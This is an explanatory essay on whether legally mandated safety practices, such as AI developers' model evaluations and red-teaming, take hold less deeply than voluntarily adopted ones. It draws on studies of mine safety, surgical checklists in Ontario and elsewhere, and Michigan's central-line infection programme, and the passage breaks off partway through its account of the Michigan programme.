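# Required and self-adopted safety practices inside AI developers

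## What it means for a safety practice to take hold

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, check them for dangerous abilities and faults before release and, to some extent, afterwards. Much of this work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. How much an evaluation reveals depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools or many attempts at a task. In red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's consent to find faults before others do. Several developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and handles severe risks from its models. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards.

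AI developers began most of these safety practices by choice, but laws, including California's and the European Union's, now require the largest developers to follow some of them. It has therefore become a practical question for AI whether required practices take hold less deeply than those people adopt voluntarily, which people in medicine and workplace safety have debated for decades. The usual cautionary example is the surgical checklist. Hospitals that chose to try one reported large falls in deaths, but Ontario saw no significant fall when it required its hospitals to use one.

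A practice has taken hold when the people who do the work carry it out properly, even when nobody is watching. A practice can take hold without making anything safer, so it helps to have separate terms for the ways it can fail to take hold and the ways it can fail to improve safety.

### Who asks for the practice

A safety practice inside an AI developer can start in four ways. A legislature or regulator can require it. The company can promise it in public, to a government or its customers, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise. Management can order it. Or the engineers who build and test the models can adopt it because they find it useful.

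A mandate is a requirement to carry out a practice, set by someone other than those who do the work. By that definition, a company's own safety framework can be a mandate for its engineers, even if its leaders adopted it freely. People tend to call public pledges and company policies "voluntary", which is true for the company but not for an engineer on the testing team who signed no pledge, wrote no policy, and now has to fill in a template.

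Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, interviewed 151 managers and workers at 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies. They were studying rules that require a firm to plan and run its own safety system, rather than rules that set specifics such as the height of a guardrail. They counted systems that head office imposes on its sites as regulation, like the government's. At the company they call Minerals Inc, a senior manager said that legislation was no great worry because the firm's internal processes were far more rigorous. From head office's perspective, the safety system was voluntary, but further down the company, a mine manager complained that some middle managers felt "forced to do things, without seeing the benefits".

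Where a practice started also doesn't determine how people feel about it later. Engineers can come to regard a test that a regulator imposed as their own, or resent one that a colleague invented. A practice has local ownership when the people who do the work regard it as theirs, can shape it and would defend it if nobody checked. A red team has local ownership of its testing if the members write their own attack scenarios and would fight a manager who cut the testing week from the schedule.

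### Fidelity and adaptation

Fidelity is how closely people carry out a practice as designed, in content, amount and quality. If a framework calls for a full evaluation of each new model with strong elicitation, but the team runs only half the tasks with one attempt at each, fidelity is low, even though the company can truthfully report that it ran the evaluation.

The term "implementation fidelity" comes from research on health and social programmes. In *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) treat adherence as its central component, with four measurable parts: content, frequency, duration, and coverage (whether everyone who should receive the programme does). Adherence is higher when practices are simple and instructions are specific. By their own account, general practitioners were almost twice as likely to follow clear, detailed recommendations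 as vague ones. Manuals, training and feedback probably help too, though Carroll and colleagues found little direct evidence on how much. They treat quality of delivery as an influence on adherence, but allow that it could be part of it. For model testing it has to be part of it, because a team can run every task on the list, on every model, for the prescribed number of hours, and still miss a dangerous ability if it doesn't seriously try to elicit it.

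Measuring fidelity is tedious but feasible. Trained coders scored videotapes of a parenting course against its manual. Staff at a residential drug-treatment programme for adolescents logged their hours, which came to about half of what the design prescribed. Without such records, it is hard to tell whether a practice failed because the idea was bad or because nobody carried it out. Evaluators call it a Type III error to blame the idea when it was never carried out, and this error is possible in any study where a mandate appears to achieve nothing.

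Some departures from a practice's design are adaptations, meaning deliberate local changes, and these may keep or destroy the part that makes the practice work. Suppose a testing team replaces an evaluation's generic hacking exercises with ones that fit the tools its own model will have. That probably improves the test. If the same team drops the repeated attempts because they are slow, it may have removed the only part that would catch a rare but dangerous success. Carroll and colleagues argue that people may change a programme as long as they keep its essential components, which researchers can identify by comparing results across studies in which different components were missing. Where nobody has done that, they want the whole programme delivered as designed. Most AI safety practices are only a few years old, so probably nobody can name their essential components with much confidence.

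*Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) reviewed reports on 542 prevention and health-promotion programmes, nearly all for children and adolescents, and concluded that how well a programme is implemented considerably affects its results. Better implementation was associated with effects two to three times as large. Among 59 studies of mentoring, programmes that monitored how staff carried out the work had a mean effect size of 0.18, against 0.06 for programmes that reported no monitoring. Another 59 studies measured aspects of implementation such as fidelity or amount more directly, and 45 of them linked better implementation to at least half of the outcomes they tracked.

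These are mostly correlations. A programme that monitors its staff probably also has more money and better managers, which must account for part of the threefold gap. The most dramatic figure in the review, a twelvefold rise in the average effect of 46 drug-prevention programmes, is even weaker evidence, because it is a regression's estimate of what would have happened if delivery had been consistent and intensive and the comparison groups had received no other help, rather than an observed result. It seems safe to believe that implementation matters, but not to trust the exact multiple.

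Two smaller findings in the review bear more directly on AI developers. First, programmes often got good results with implementation at around 60%, few exceeded 80%, and no study documented 100% for all providers, so patchy compliance with a mandate does not prove that the mandate failed. Second, in two studies that used both methods, staff reports of their own delivery predicted none of three outcomes, while independent observers' records predicted all three in one study and two in the other. Two studies are not many, but the finding is relevant because much of what outsiders know about testing inside AI developers is self-reported.

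### Ritual compliance and decoupling

At one of the low-ranked mines in the 2009 study, workers had to fill in a written job safety analysis card at the start of every shift and every new job. Many told Gunningham and Sinclair that management hadn't given them adequate training or time for the cards, and would get angry at them for wasting time if they stopped to fill one in for each new procedure. "They are always at you to improve production," a crew member said. Under those conditions, a sensible worker learns to treat the card as paperwork. *Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast* (Gunningham and Sinclair 2011), a later paper on five mines of a single coal company, reported that some middle managers admitted they just went through the motions when giving safety briefings.

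Researchers call this ritual compliance: people carry out the visible steps of a requirement without pursuing its purpose. It has an obvious counterpart in model testing. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming of generative AI or worked close to it. One of them had tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by state agencies and by firms that monitor the internet. Another worked at a social media company in a team of four, each with an assigned set of keywords, and the team's discussions never went beyond the keywords. A tester who tries every word on such a list, records that the chatbot repeated none of them and asks nothing further has complied ritually. (Seventeen interviews, partly through personal referrals, can show that this happens. They can't show how often.)

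"Decoupling" refers to two gaps that call for different remedies. The first is between formal policy and daily practice. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt departments, rules and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, and that doing so brings them resources and improves their chances of survival. The formal structure is therefore partly ceremonial, and organisations keep it somewhat separate from the work itself. A company has this gap if its plans provide for adversarial testing but a manager hints on the fifth day that the attackers had better let the defenders win, as one red-teamer described to Ren and colleagues.

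The other gap is between means and ends: people follow the policy faithfully, but it doesn't produce the intended result. A team might put every biology question in its framework to a new model, honestly and with good elicitation, and still learn little about whether the model would help a real attacker, because the questions were the wrong ones. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap has become the more common and consequential of the two, since demands for accountability now push organisations to do what their policies say. They expect it where it is hard to trace how an activity leads to the goal. Organisations in that position become more complex internally, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their core goals.

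Neither gap proves bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures developed gaps between policy and practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the firm, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unintentionally.

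The distinction matters for mandates because closing one gap can widen the other. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) makes this argument about sustainability labels for products such as timber and fish. In an opaque field, outsiders struggle to see what people do or what effect it has. Those who set standards there worry about cheating, so they use concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives, which do improve compliance. But the right action in such a field usually varies from place to place, and uniform rules leave people little room to find it. The paper suggests remedies such as getting adopters to take on the goal as their own and allowing special versions of a standard for special conditions. It uses labels to illustrate its theory and doesn't test it. Still, AI testing does seem to fit its description of an opaque field, because outsiders rarely see how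 hard a developer tried to elicit an ability, and even insiders can't be sure what a test score implies about harm in the world. A looser rule would give up some compliance, though, as with the doctors who followed vague recommendations less often than specific ones.

### The case for shallow and the case for deep

This suggests that mandated practices will take hold only shallowly, for two reasons. First, people may be less motivated to follow rules that someone else sets. Gunningham and Sinclair draw on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to obey rules when they see the process behind them as fair and can take part in it. Those who obey only because of audits and penalties have no reason to do more than an audit can detect. A rule-maker can partly offset this problem by consulting the people who must follow the mandate. Second, an inspector can count cards,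 published frameworks and completed tests much more easily than she can judge whether the testers tried hard, so people tend to put their effort into what she can see.

The opposite prediction rests on the resources and authority that testers lack when their work is optional. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Red-teaming often started only after the company had built the product, when a serious finding meant expensive rework and angry managers. A rule that no model ships without a certain test gives the testing team a claim on staff and computing time, and some authority to delay a release. It also protects a careful company from rivals who would otherwise skip the test and ship sooner.

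An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her firm would aim to be not the least compliant in AI safety but "the second least", because the safest firm sacrifices customer experience and regulators bother only with the worst. Both supporters and critics of mandatory rules can cite her remark. It shows that a firm acting alone on safety puts itself at a disadvantage, which a common rule could remove. It also shows that when enforcement is weak, companies do just enough to avoid regulators' attention.

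Gunningham and Sinclair, who are generally sceptical of safety management systems, quote an earlier assessment that mandatory ones appear to have "the clearest and strongest effects", but warn that there is little evidence of any sort. *Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast*, their study of two mining companies, reports more mixed results than its title suggests. Minerals Inc imposed uniform standards and audits on every site, and its recordable incidents fell steadily, though its worst mine still performed about twice as badly as its best. Coal Company had until recently let each mine run safety in its own way, and the spread across its eight mines was very similar. Each ranking compares mines only within one company, so the rankings don't show which approach was safer overall. But Coal Company's worst mines suggest that freedom from head office is not enough to produce ownership and good practice.

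A model that Klein and Sorra published in 1996 offers a way to reconcile the two predictions. It holds that how well people use something new depends on how well it fits their values and on the implementation climate, which is how far they think their organisation expects, supports and rewards its use. In *Implementing computer technology*, Holahan, Aronson and colleagues studied the use of computers in science teaching at 69 schools. They tested these factors along with the organisation's general openness to change, and reported strong support. Applied to safety practices, the model implies that a mandate can do much to improve the climate, because managers and legislators can set expectations and provide money, but they can't order people to find a practice worthwhile. One would then expect engineers to do little more than comply with a well-funded mandate for a test they think pointless,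 and to skip a test they love but nobody funds whenever a deadline is close.

The two best mines in the 2011 paper had both enforcement and ownership. Every mine in that company had the same database of safety tasks, and nobody could remove a task until someone had dealt with it. But only these two had senior managers who insisted that people use the database and demanded explanations for anything overdue. The same managers asked workers for their views when introducing new safety measures, told them what had come of each report, and stopped production over safety concerns. Workers there reported far more near misses than workers elsewhere in the company. Enforcement and ownership grew together, which is some evidence against the idea that one drives out the other.

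### Reach against fidelity

Even if mandates do go shallower, they may still do more good, because they reach people who would never have volunteered. A crude formula shows the trade, with invented numbers throughout:

benefit = share of sites reached × fidelity

Suppose 30% of sites adopt a practice by choice and carry it out at 80% fidelity. The benefit is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, where 1 means every site carries out the practice perfectly. If a mandate reaches all sites but they carry it out at only 35% fidelity, the benefit is higher, at 1.00 × 0.35 = 0.35, even though the sites using the practice carry it out less faithfully. The mandate would match voluntary adoption at 24% fidelity.

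If the volunteers carry on at 80%, they still contribute 0.24 by themselves, and the other 70% of sites need to manage only about 16% to bring the overall average up to 35%. Anything above zero at the new sites is then a gain. In this simple model, a mandate can do net harm only by making the volunteers worse, say because an official template replaces the better version they had developed. If everyone ends up at 20%, the total is 0.20, which is less than the volunteers contributed alone. The effect of a mandate therefore depends largely on whether it damages the practice where it was already healthy, and studies that report only an average can't show whether this happens.

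The formula also assumes that half the fidelity brings half the benefit. Durlak and DuPre found good results at around 60% fidelity, but that doesn't show what happens at 35%. If a practice did nothing below 50%, the uniform 35% mandate would have no benefit, while the voluntary version would still score 0.24. Sites also differ in how much is at stake. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a practice that reached 30% of developers could cover nearly all of the severe risk or hardly any of it.

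### Who volunteers

Comparing places that chose a practice with places that had to adopt it can overstate the benefit of choice, because the volunteers were often better to begin with. They tend to have the money, interested staff and competent management that would have produced good results under almost any arrangement. Durlak and DuPre illustrate this selection problem with a parenting programme open to a whole diverse community. It might attract and keep fewer than 5% of eligible parents, nearly all of them white and well off, and success with those parents would be poor evidence about the rest.

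The two mines that did best in the 2011 paper, where worker ownership was high, had been among the worst in the company until about five years before. Management closed them, dismissed the workforce and reopened them with staff it had picked, favouring people it thought sympathetic to its aims. These mines scored 51 and 62 on a combined measure of injury statistics and audits, where lower is better, and the other three scored 77, 96 and 98. Gunningham and Sinclair attribute the gap to culture, and they make a decent case that neither equipment nor the safety system can explain it. They also acknowledge that selective recruitment gave the best mines a fresh start. The comparison can't show whether asking workers for their views would have improved safety as much with the old workforce.

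Comparing the same sites before and after they adopt a practice avoids some of this, but the result also includes the secular trend, the change that was happening anyway. In New South Wales coal mining, the lost-time injury rate fell from 48.2 in 1997/98 to 21.4 in 2004/05, so any mine that introduced a new safety system during those years could have pointed to a large improvement. The best remedy is to assign the practice to some sites at random and not to others, though Durlak and DuPre found that comparison groups nearly always receive some similar help from elsewhere.

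Companies that volunteer for a standard aren't always the better performers. Wijen cites research in which voluntary standards attracted poor performers, presumably firms that wanted the label as cover. Among AI developers, volunteers seem more likely to be good performers, since a company that wrote a safety framework before any law required one probably employed people who wanted to write it. When laws bring in the remaining developers, the average quality of frameworks will probably fall, and this could happen even if no company becomes more careless. In the invented example, average fidelity among the sites using the practice drops from 80% to 35% even though every volunteer stays at 80%.

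## Surgical checklists in Ontario and in hospitals that chose them

There is decent evidence that many surgeons and nurses who had to use the surgical checklist merely ticked its boxes. But this may not fully explain the contrast between Ontario and the hospitals that chose the checklist. Ontario also left out the team training that more successful programmes provided, and the result that made the checklist famous probably overstated its benefit.

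### The checklist and the study that made it famous

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the checklist in June 2008. It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud during three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, check that someone has marked the site of the operation, and go over risks such as allergies and expected blood loss. Just before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the team confirms the patient, site and procedure, and anyone with a concern raises it. Before the patient leaves the room, the team records the procedure, counts the instruments and discusses recovery. The conversation probably matters as much as the checks, because it gives a nurse who has noticed a problem a set time to mention it.

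In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. The rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%, and the death rate from 1.5% to 0.8%. NEJM Clinician's *Simple checklist reduces postoperative complications* (2009) compared the three months before the checklist with the three months after and noted benefits in both rich and poor settings.

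The study had no comparison hospitals, so it couldn't separate the checklist's effect from any longer-term trend, or from the extra care people take when they know researchers are watching. The checklist also prompted staff to provide basic care, such as using pulse oximeters (which measure oxygen in the blood) and giving antibiotics to prevent infection. All eight hospitals already had both but hadn't used them consistently, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. A hospital that already used both consistently would have had less to gain from the checklist.

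### Ontario's requirement and its results

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report the percentage of operations in which they used a surgical checklist, and it published each hospital's figure. The rule only required reporting, but it gave managers a reason to want a high figure, so surgeons and nurses may have seen little difference between it and a requirement to use the checklist.

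Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked all 133 of the province's surgical hospitals when they had started using a checklist, and were able to analyse 101 of them. All 101 had started between June 2008 and September 2010, 37 of them in April 2010. For each hospital, the researchers compared a three-month period ending three months before it started using the checklist with one beginning three months after, to exclude the transition.

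The hospitals performed 109,341 operations in the earlier period and 106,370 in the later one. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share who died in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%. The odds ratio was 0.91, which for an event this rare means a fall of about 9%. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.80 to 1.03. That range includes 1, which would mean no change, so the fall wasn't statistically significant. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

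After the checklists were introduced, fewer patients had to go back to the operating theatre unexpectedly (1.78%, down from 1.94%), but recorded deep-vein clots rose from 0.03% to 0.07%. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, but one would expect several such results by chance among 101 hospitals.

Hospitals reported 92% compliance with the checklist for April to June 2010 and at least 98% after that. The ministry required no team training before reporting began. Ninety-seven of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme, but the study doesn't show how much any of these involved.

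### Recorded use and observed use

Figures of 98% and above should by themselves raise suspicion, because few of the programmes in Durlak and DuPre's review exceeded 80%. In Ontario, a nurse in the operating theatre often decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and that nurse had to go on working with the surgeon.

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in eight Canadian provinces in 2011, including 17 in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that people marked it complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because otherwise a manager would want to know why the operation had gone ahead. Others described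 colleagues who were out of the room, talked over the reading or rolled their eyes. Management had often announced the checklist by email or memo, and many staff said they had not been trained to use it.

This is a nearly pure case of ritual compliance. But Gagliardi and colleagues invited 607 doctors and interviewed only 22, and doctors with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The interviews can't show in what share of Ontario's operations staff really discussed the checklist instead of just ticking it.

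Direct observation elsewhere suggests that the share could have been low. In his editorial accompanying the Ontario study, excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, Harvard patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape cites British observers who found 55% compliance with the checks before surgery and only 9% with those after it. British hospitals were also required to use the checklist, and almost all had reported using it. At a children's hospital, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found compliance suboptimal across 854 observations at ten hospitals, although hospitals in the state had called the checklist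 standard practice.

More recent work has found similar gaps. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist* reports an audit of patient charts at 172 Ethiopian health facilities between December 2020 and May 2021. The facilities had told the national data system that 81% of their checklists were complete. The auditors found that 60.8% were complete among operations where staff had used a checklist. About 41% of all the operations they audited had a properly completed one. Real use may have been lower still, because the audit relied on written records.

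After a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, researchers there examined whether patients did better when the team completed it. Teams had completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues report that, compared with the period before the checklist, the odds ratio for death was 0.23 when the team completed it, 1.16 when they completed part of it and 1.57 when they skipped it.

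Selection probably explains most of this pattern, which would otherwise make full completion one of the most effective treatments in medicine. Teams skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding to death and there is no time, and such patients die more often whether or not the team completes it. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found that staff at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal hadn't filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations.

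So hospital records greatly overstate use of the checklist, including under mandates in several countries. These studies don't compare *observed* use between hospitals that had to adopt the checklist and hospitals that volunteered. Leape thinks most hospitals struggle with it.

### Programmes that trained their teams

The usual contrast with Ontario is the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) studied its national team training programme in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They practised challenging one another over safety risks and using checklists to guide briefings before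 operations and debriefings afterwards. Coaches then interviewed staff at each hospital by telephone every quarter for a year.

Annual deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had the training. In 34 that hadn't yet had it, they fell by 7%, which was not a significant change. The difference looks less impressive in the underlying rates, which went from 17 deaths per 1,000 operations to 14 in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others. The trained hospitals started out worse, and hospitals tend to improve after a bad year anyway. To account for this, Neily and colleagues matched hospitals on their earlier records, and estimated that the decline was about 50% greater with training. Deaths also fell further with each additional quarter in the programme. But regional directors had ranked the training dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the early groups may have been the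 ones most likely to improve.

Gawande and others treat this programme as a success for good implementation, which seems fair, but it was also mandatory. A few hospitals volunteered in August 2006, a senior official sent out a memorandum in October, and the programme became compulsory in January 2007. The 34 untrained hospitals in the comparison were due to be trained later under the same policy.

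The Dutch SURPASS study is harder to compare with Ontario because its checklist is far longer than WHO's and covers care from before the operation until discharge. Deaths fell by 47% relative to comparison hospitals, after almost a year of work to introduce the checklist.

The only randomised evidence here comes from Norway. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually gets the checklist but in random order, so units still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started. The researchers invited five surgical specialties at two hospitals, and none declined. They adapted the checklist to Norwegian practice and introduced it with standard lectures and materials.

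Complications fell from 19.9% of operations before the checklist to 11.5% of those in which the team completed all three parts of it. Teams did so in 73.4% of operations after it was introduced. The complication rate across all of those operations was 12.4%, which implies a rate of about 15% where the team skipped some or all of the checklist. That is also well below 19.9%, so something besides completing the checklist must have helped. Part of it was probably the mix of patients, since orthopaedic operations, which had relatively few complications, rose from a third of the sample to more than half. After adjustment for this and other differences, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the fall wasn't statistically significant, and nearly all of it happened at the smaller hospital. The trial also randomised only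 five units, which is a small number.

South Carolina tried to introduce surgical checklists statewide without requiring them. All its hospitals were invited to join a twelve-step programme, which included local changes to the checklist, small-scale trials and coaching based on observation, according to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Fourteen hospitals, which performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, had finished the programme by December 2013. Their 30-day death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the other 44 hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%, according to *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017). The reported difference between the two groups was 22%.

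The two groups had similar death rates and trends before the programme began, which supports the comparison. But the 14 hospitals were self-selected, both by joining and by finishing, and any that joined and dropped out are counted among the other 44. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, reports that sites implemented the checklist more fully when their leaders took part, front-line staff were engaged, and the hospital invested more money and time. Hospitals with those advantages might well have cut their death rates during those years through some other project. More than a quarter of the gap comes from the rise in death rates at the other hospitals, which may have been random variation.

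### How much Ontario could have missed

Atul Gawande replied to the Ontario study in a guest post on the blog The Incidental Economist. Gawande is a surgeon who helped develop the WHO checklist, and he directs Ariadne Labs, which later ran the South Carolina programme with the state's hospitals. He wrote that it was very hard to conclude anything from the study. It was underpowered, because it covered only three months before the checklist and three months after, and included many operations with almost no risk of death (a fifth were on eyes). The published rates imply roughly 765 deaths in the earlier period and 700 in the later one. Chance could fairly easily produce a difference of that size, or hide a larger one.

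Urbach and colleagues maintain that 200,000 operations gave them ample power, but they and their critics have different sizes of effect in mind. The lower end of Ontario's confidence interval is 0.80, so the data rule out anything like the halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009, but not a fall of up to a fifth. The 18% fall in the Veterans hospitals would fit inside the interval. Even the 9% fall that Ontario observed, if it was real, would mean one death avoided for roughly every 1,700 operations, which is a large benefit for a few minutes of talking. People who cite Ontario as proof that the mandate failed often seem to treat "no significant reduction" as "no effect", which is a much stronger claim.

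Gawande also criticises the study's design for measuring deaths too soon. Deaths at the Veterans hospitals took three months to start falling and then kept falling for a year, whereas the Ontario data ended six months after each hospital began using the checklist. This is a reasonable point, but the 2009 study also used three-month periods, and its hospitals had introduced the checklist in a week to a month. Gawande answers that a few sites with eager leaders can adopt the checklist within weeks, but a whole system takes much longer. His example is Scotland, which began a multi-year programme in 2008, with local champions in every hospital, and whose surgical death rate then fell by an average of 0.06% a year. If he means percentage points, as seems likely, Ontario's rate fell by the same amount between two periods nine months apart. The Scottish fall continued for three years, but Urbach's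 study can't show whether Ontario's did.

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a response to their critics, Urbach and colleagues complain that few people considered that the checklist might not do very much. The halving of deaths reported in 2009 would exceed both the combined effects of the checklist's individual items and earlier estimates of how many surgical deaths even perfect care could prevent. North American hospitals had also monitored patients' oxygen for decades and had long had to verify identity and mark the surgical site. For these reasons, the 2009 figure is hard to believe as a forecast for Ontario. Urbach's own study had no comparison group either, but surgical death rates tend to fall over time, so that trend would more likely have exaggerated the checklist's benefit than hidden it.

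Inpatient surgery in Ontario had room for a large improvement, but it didn't happen within six months. The inpatient death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly higher than the starting rate in the 2009 study, and it fell only to 1.58%. PSNet's summary of the Ontario study raises the possibility that surgery there was already too safe to improve, because complications and deaths were about as low before the checklist as they were after it in earlier studies. But those overall rates include day surgery, which made up more than 60% of the Ontario operations.

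### The mandate or the missing training

Urbach thinks compulsion may have been part of the problem. He told Newsday that hospitals can transform a culture when they develop such measures themselves, with motivated people, but "if it is mandated, it may not achieve the same result." Leape thinks Ontario got its result most likely because teams didn't really use the checklist. He would not have required it yet, because "regulation works best when a practice of unquestioned value has become the norm". Gawande suspects that a government mandate achieves little without a serious effort to change how surgical teams work.

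Ontario pressured hospitals to adopt the checklist without requiring them to train anyone, and these opinions don't separate the effects of the two. Comparison with the other programmes helps to do so.

| Programme | Who decided | Training and support | Deaths, before and after | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Province required public reporting | None required; hospitals' own efforts varied | 0.71% to 0.65% | None |
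| US Veterans hospitals | National leadership, after a few volunteers | Joint training day and a year of coaching | 1.7% to 1.4% | Untrained hospitals, 1.5% to 1.4% |
| Norway | Specialties accepted an invitation | Standard lectures and materials | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | Specialties still waiting |
| South Carolina | Hospitals volunteered | Twelve steps, with coaching | 3.38% to 2.84% | Other hospitals, 3.50% to 3.71% |

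The patients differ too much for anyone to rank the programmes by these figures. The useful comparison is between the Veterans hospitals and Ontario. Both programmes were mandatory, and the Veterans one, which included training, had the larger fall in deaths. Within the Veterans system, both groups of hospitals were under the same mandate, so compulsion can't explain the difference between them. That difference reflects the training and the briefings that came with it, plus whatever bias remains from the order in which hospitals were trained. This is fairly good evidence that a mandate doesn't prevent a practice from working.

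Testing whether compulsion does any harm would require hospitals that chose the checklist and received no more help than Ontario's did. The closest available group is the Ontario hospitals that started before April 2010. Urbach and colleagues assumed that these early adopters were keener, but found that they did no better. The test is weak because a nurse at an early hospital may have had no more say than one at a late hospital, and because splitting the deaths into smaller groups reduces statistical power even further. Still, it is some evidence against the theory that the checklist would have worked better in Ontario if hospitals had been more enthusiastic.

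Training doesn't guarantee better outcomes either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British orthopaedic programme that used a training video and group teaching. Deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, but neither change was significant. In an American programme with team training, monitoring and coaching, the death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after, though infections after bowel surgery halved.

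In *Lesson from the VA's Team Training Program* (2011), Neily and colleagues, who led the Veterans programme, explain why they think it worked. They made the briefings and debriefings compulsory but let each hospital write its own checklist and try it in one specialty first. Many participants later told them that the requirement had given them something to focus on. Support from a hospital's leaders was the best predictor of whether the briefings took hold. The quarterly calls helped teams overcome obstacles and also let them know that somebody expected a change. Neily and colleagues are describing their own programme, so their account may be somewhat favourable. But the approach they describe resembles that of the two best Australian mines, where managers enforced the system and also listened to the people who used it.

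It also suggests a limit to Leape's advice that each hospital should make the checklist its own. Most of the Canadian staff whom Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed said their hospitals had modified it considerably, often to fit the way people already worked. Some had changed who needed to be present, or moved parts of it out of the operating theatre, and so lost the moments when the whole team had to talk. Changes like these can remove what makes the checklist useful. The Veterans hospitals could change the wording but still had to hold the conversation.

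Many interviewees on the Canadian wards resented a checklist that management had imposed, and said that staff should have helped to adapt and introduce it. But a nurse in Nova Scotia thought people might be more diligent if it were mandatory, and several others wanted random audits by outsiders, with consequences for teams that didn't comply.

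## Central-line infections in Michigan and in England

Surgical checklist programmes differed so much in training and patients that it is hard to tell what effect compulsion had. Efforts to prevent central-line infections allow a somewhat closer comparison, because two programmes promoted nearly the same practices under different leadership. In Michigan, more than 100 intensive care units volunteered for a programme led by a university and the state's hospital association, and infections fell by about 80%. When a government agency tried to repeat this in England, infections fell there too, but just as fast in units that hadn't joined yet. Many English staff felt that the government had imposed the programme on them. However, English hospitals had already spent years under compulsory infection control, which may well have worked, so England is not clearly another case, like Ontario's checklist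 mandate, of a requirement failing to take hold.

### The Keystone programme

A central line is a narrow tube that doctors insert into a large vein, with its tip close to the heart, to deliver drugs and fluids. It can also let bacteria into the blood. Hospitals measure the resulting infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one day with a line in place for one patient.

Michigan's Keystone programme asked staff to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, choose the vein under the collarbone where possible, and remove any line the patient no longer needed. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 2.3 within three months and 1.4 after eighteen. A unit with ten patients on central lines would go from an infection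 every two weeks to one every ten weeks. The lower rates lasted for at least another eighteen months.

The original study had no comparison group and relied on hospitals' own reports, but later research makes the effect more believable. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis in which deaths in hospital fell at 95 Keystone hospitals compared with 364 others in the region, although the fall in deaths within 30 days was not significantly different. It also cites a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

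### Why Keystone may have worked

Press coverage often credited the checklist that summarised the five practices. After Keystone ended, two of its leaders and three social scientists developed the more complicated, six-part explanation in the 2011 paper.

The first is peer pressure. Forty units signed up after an invitation in the hospital association's newsletter, others heard and asked to join, and the programme eventually covered 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think that by then most units may not have felt able to stay out, even though joining was voluntary.

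Second, the programme built a dense network among the units. Hundreds of people joined weekly conference calls in the first six weeks, and as many as 500 attended the residential workshops held every six months. Teams presented their successes and discussed how to handle colleagues who refused to cooperate. Doctors often resist managers' rules but tend to care what other doctors think of them.

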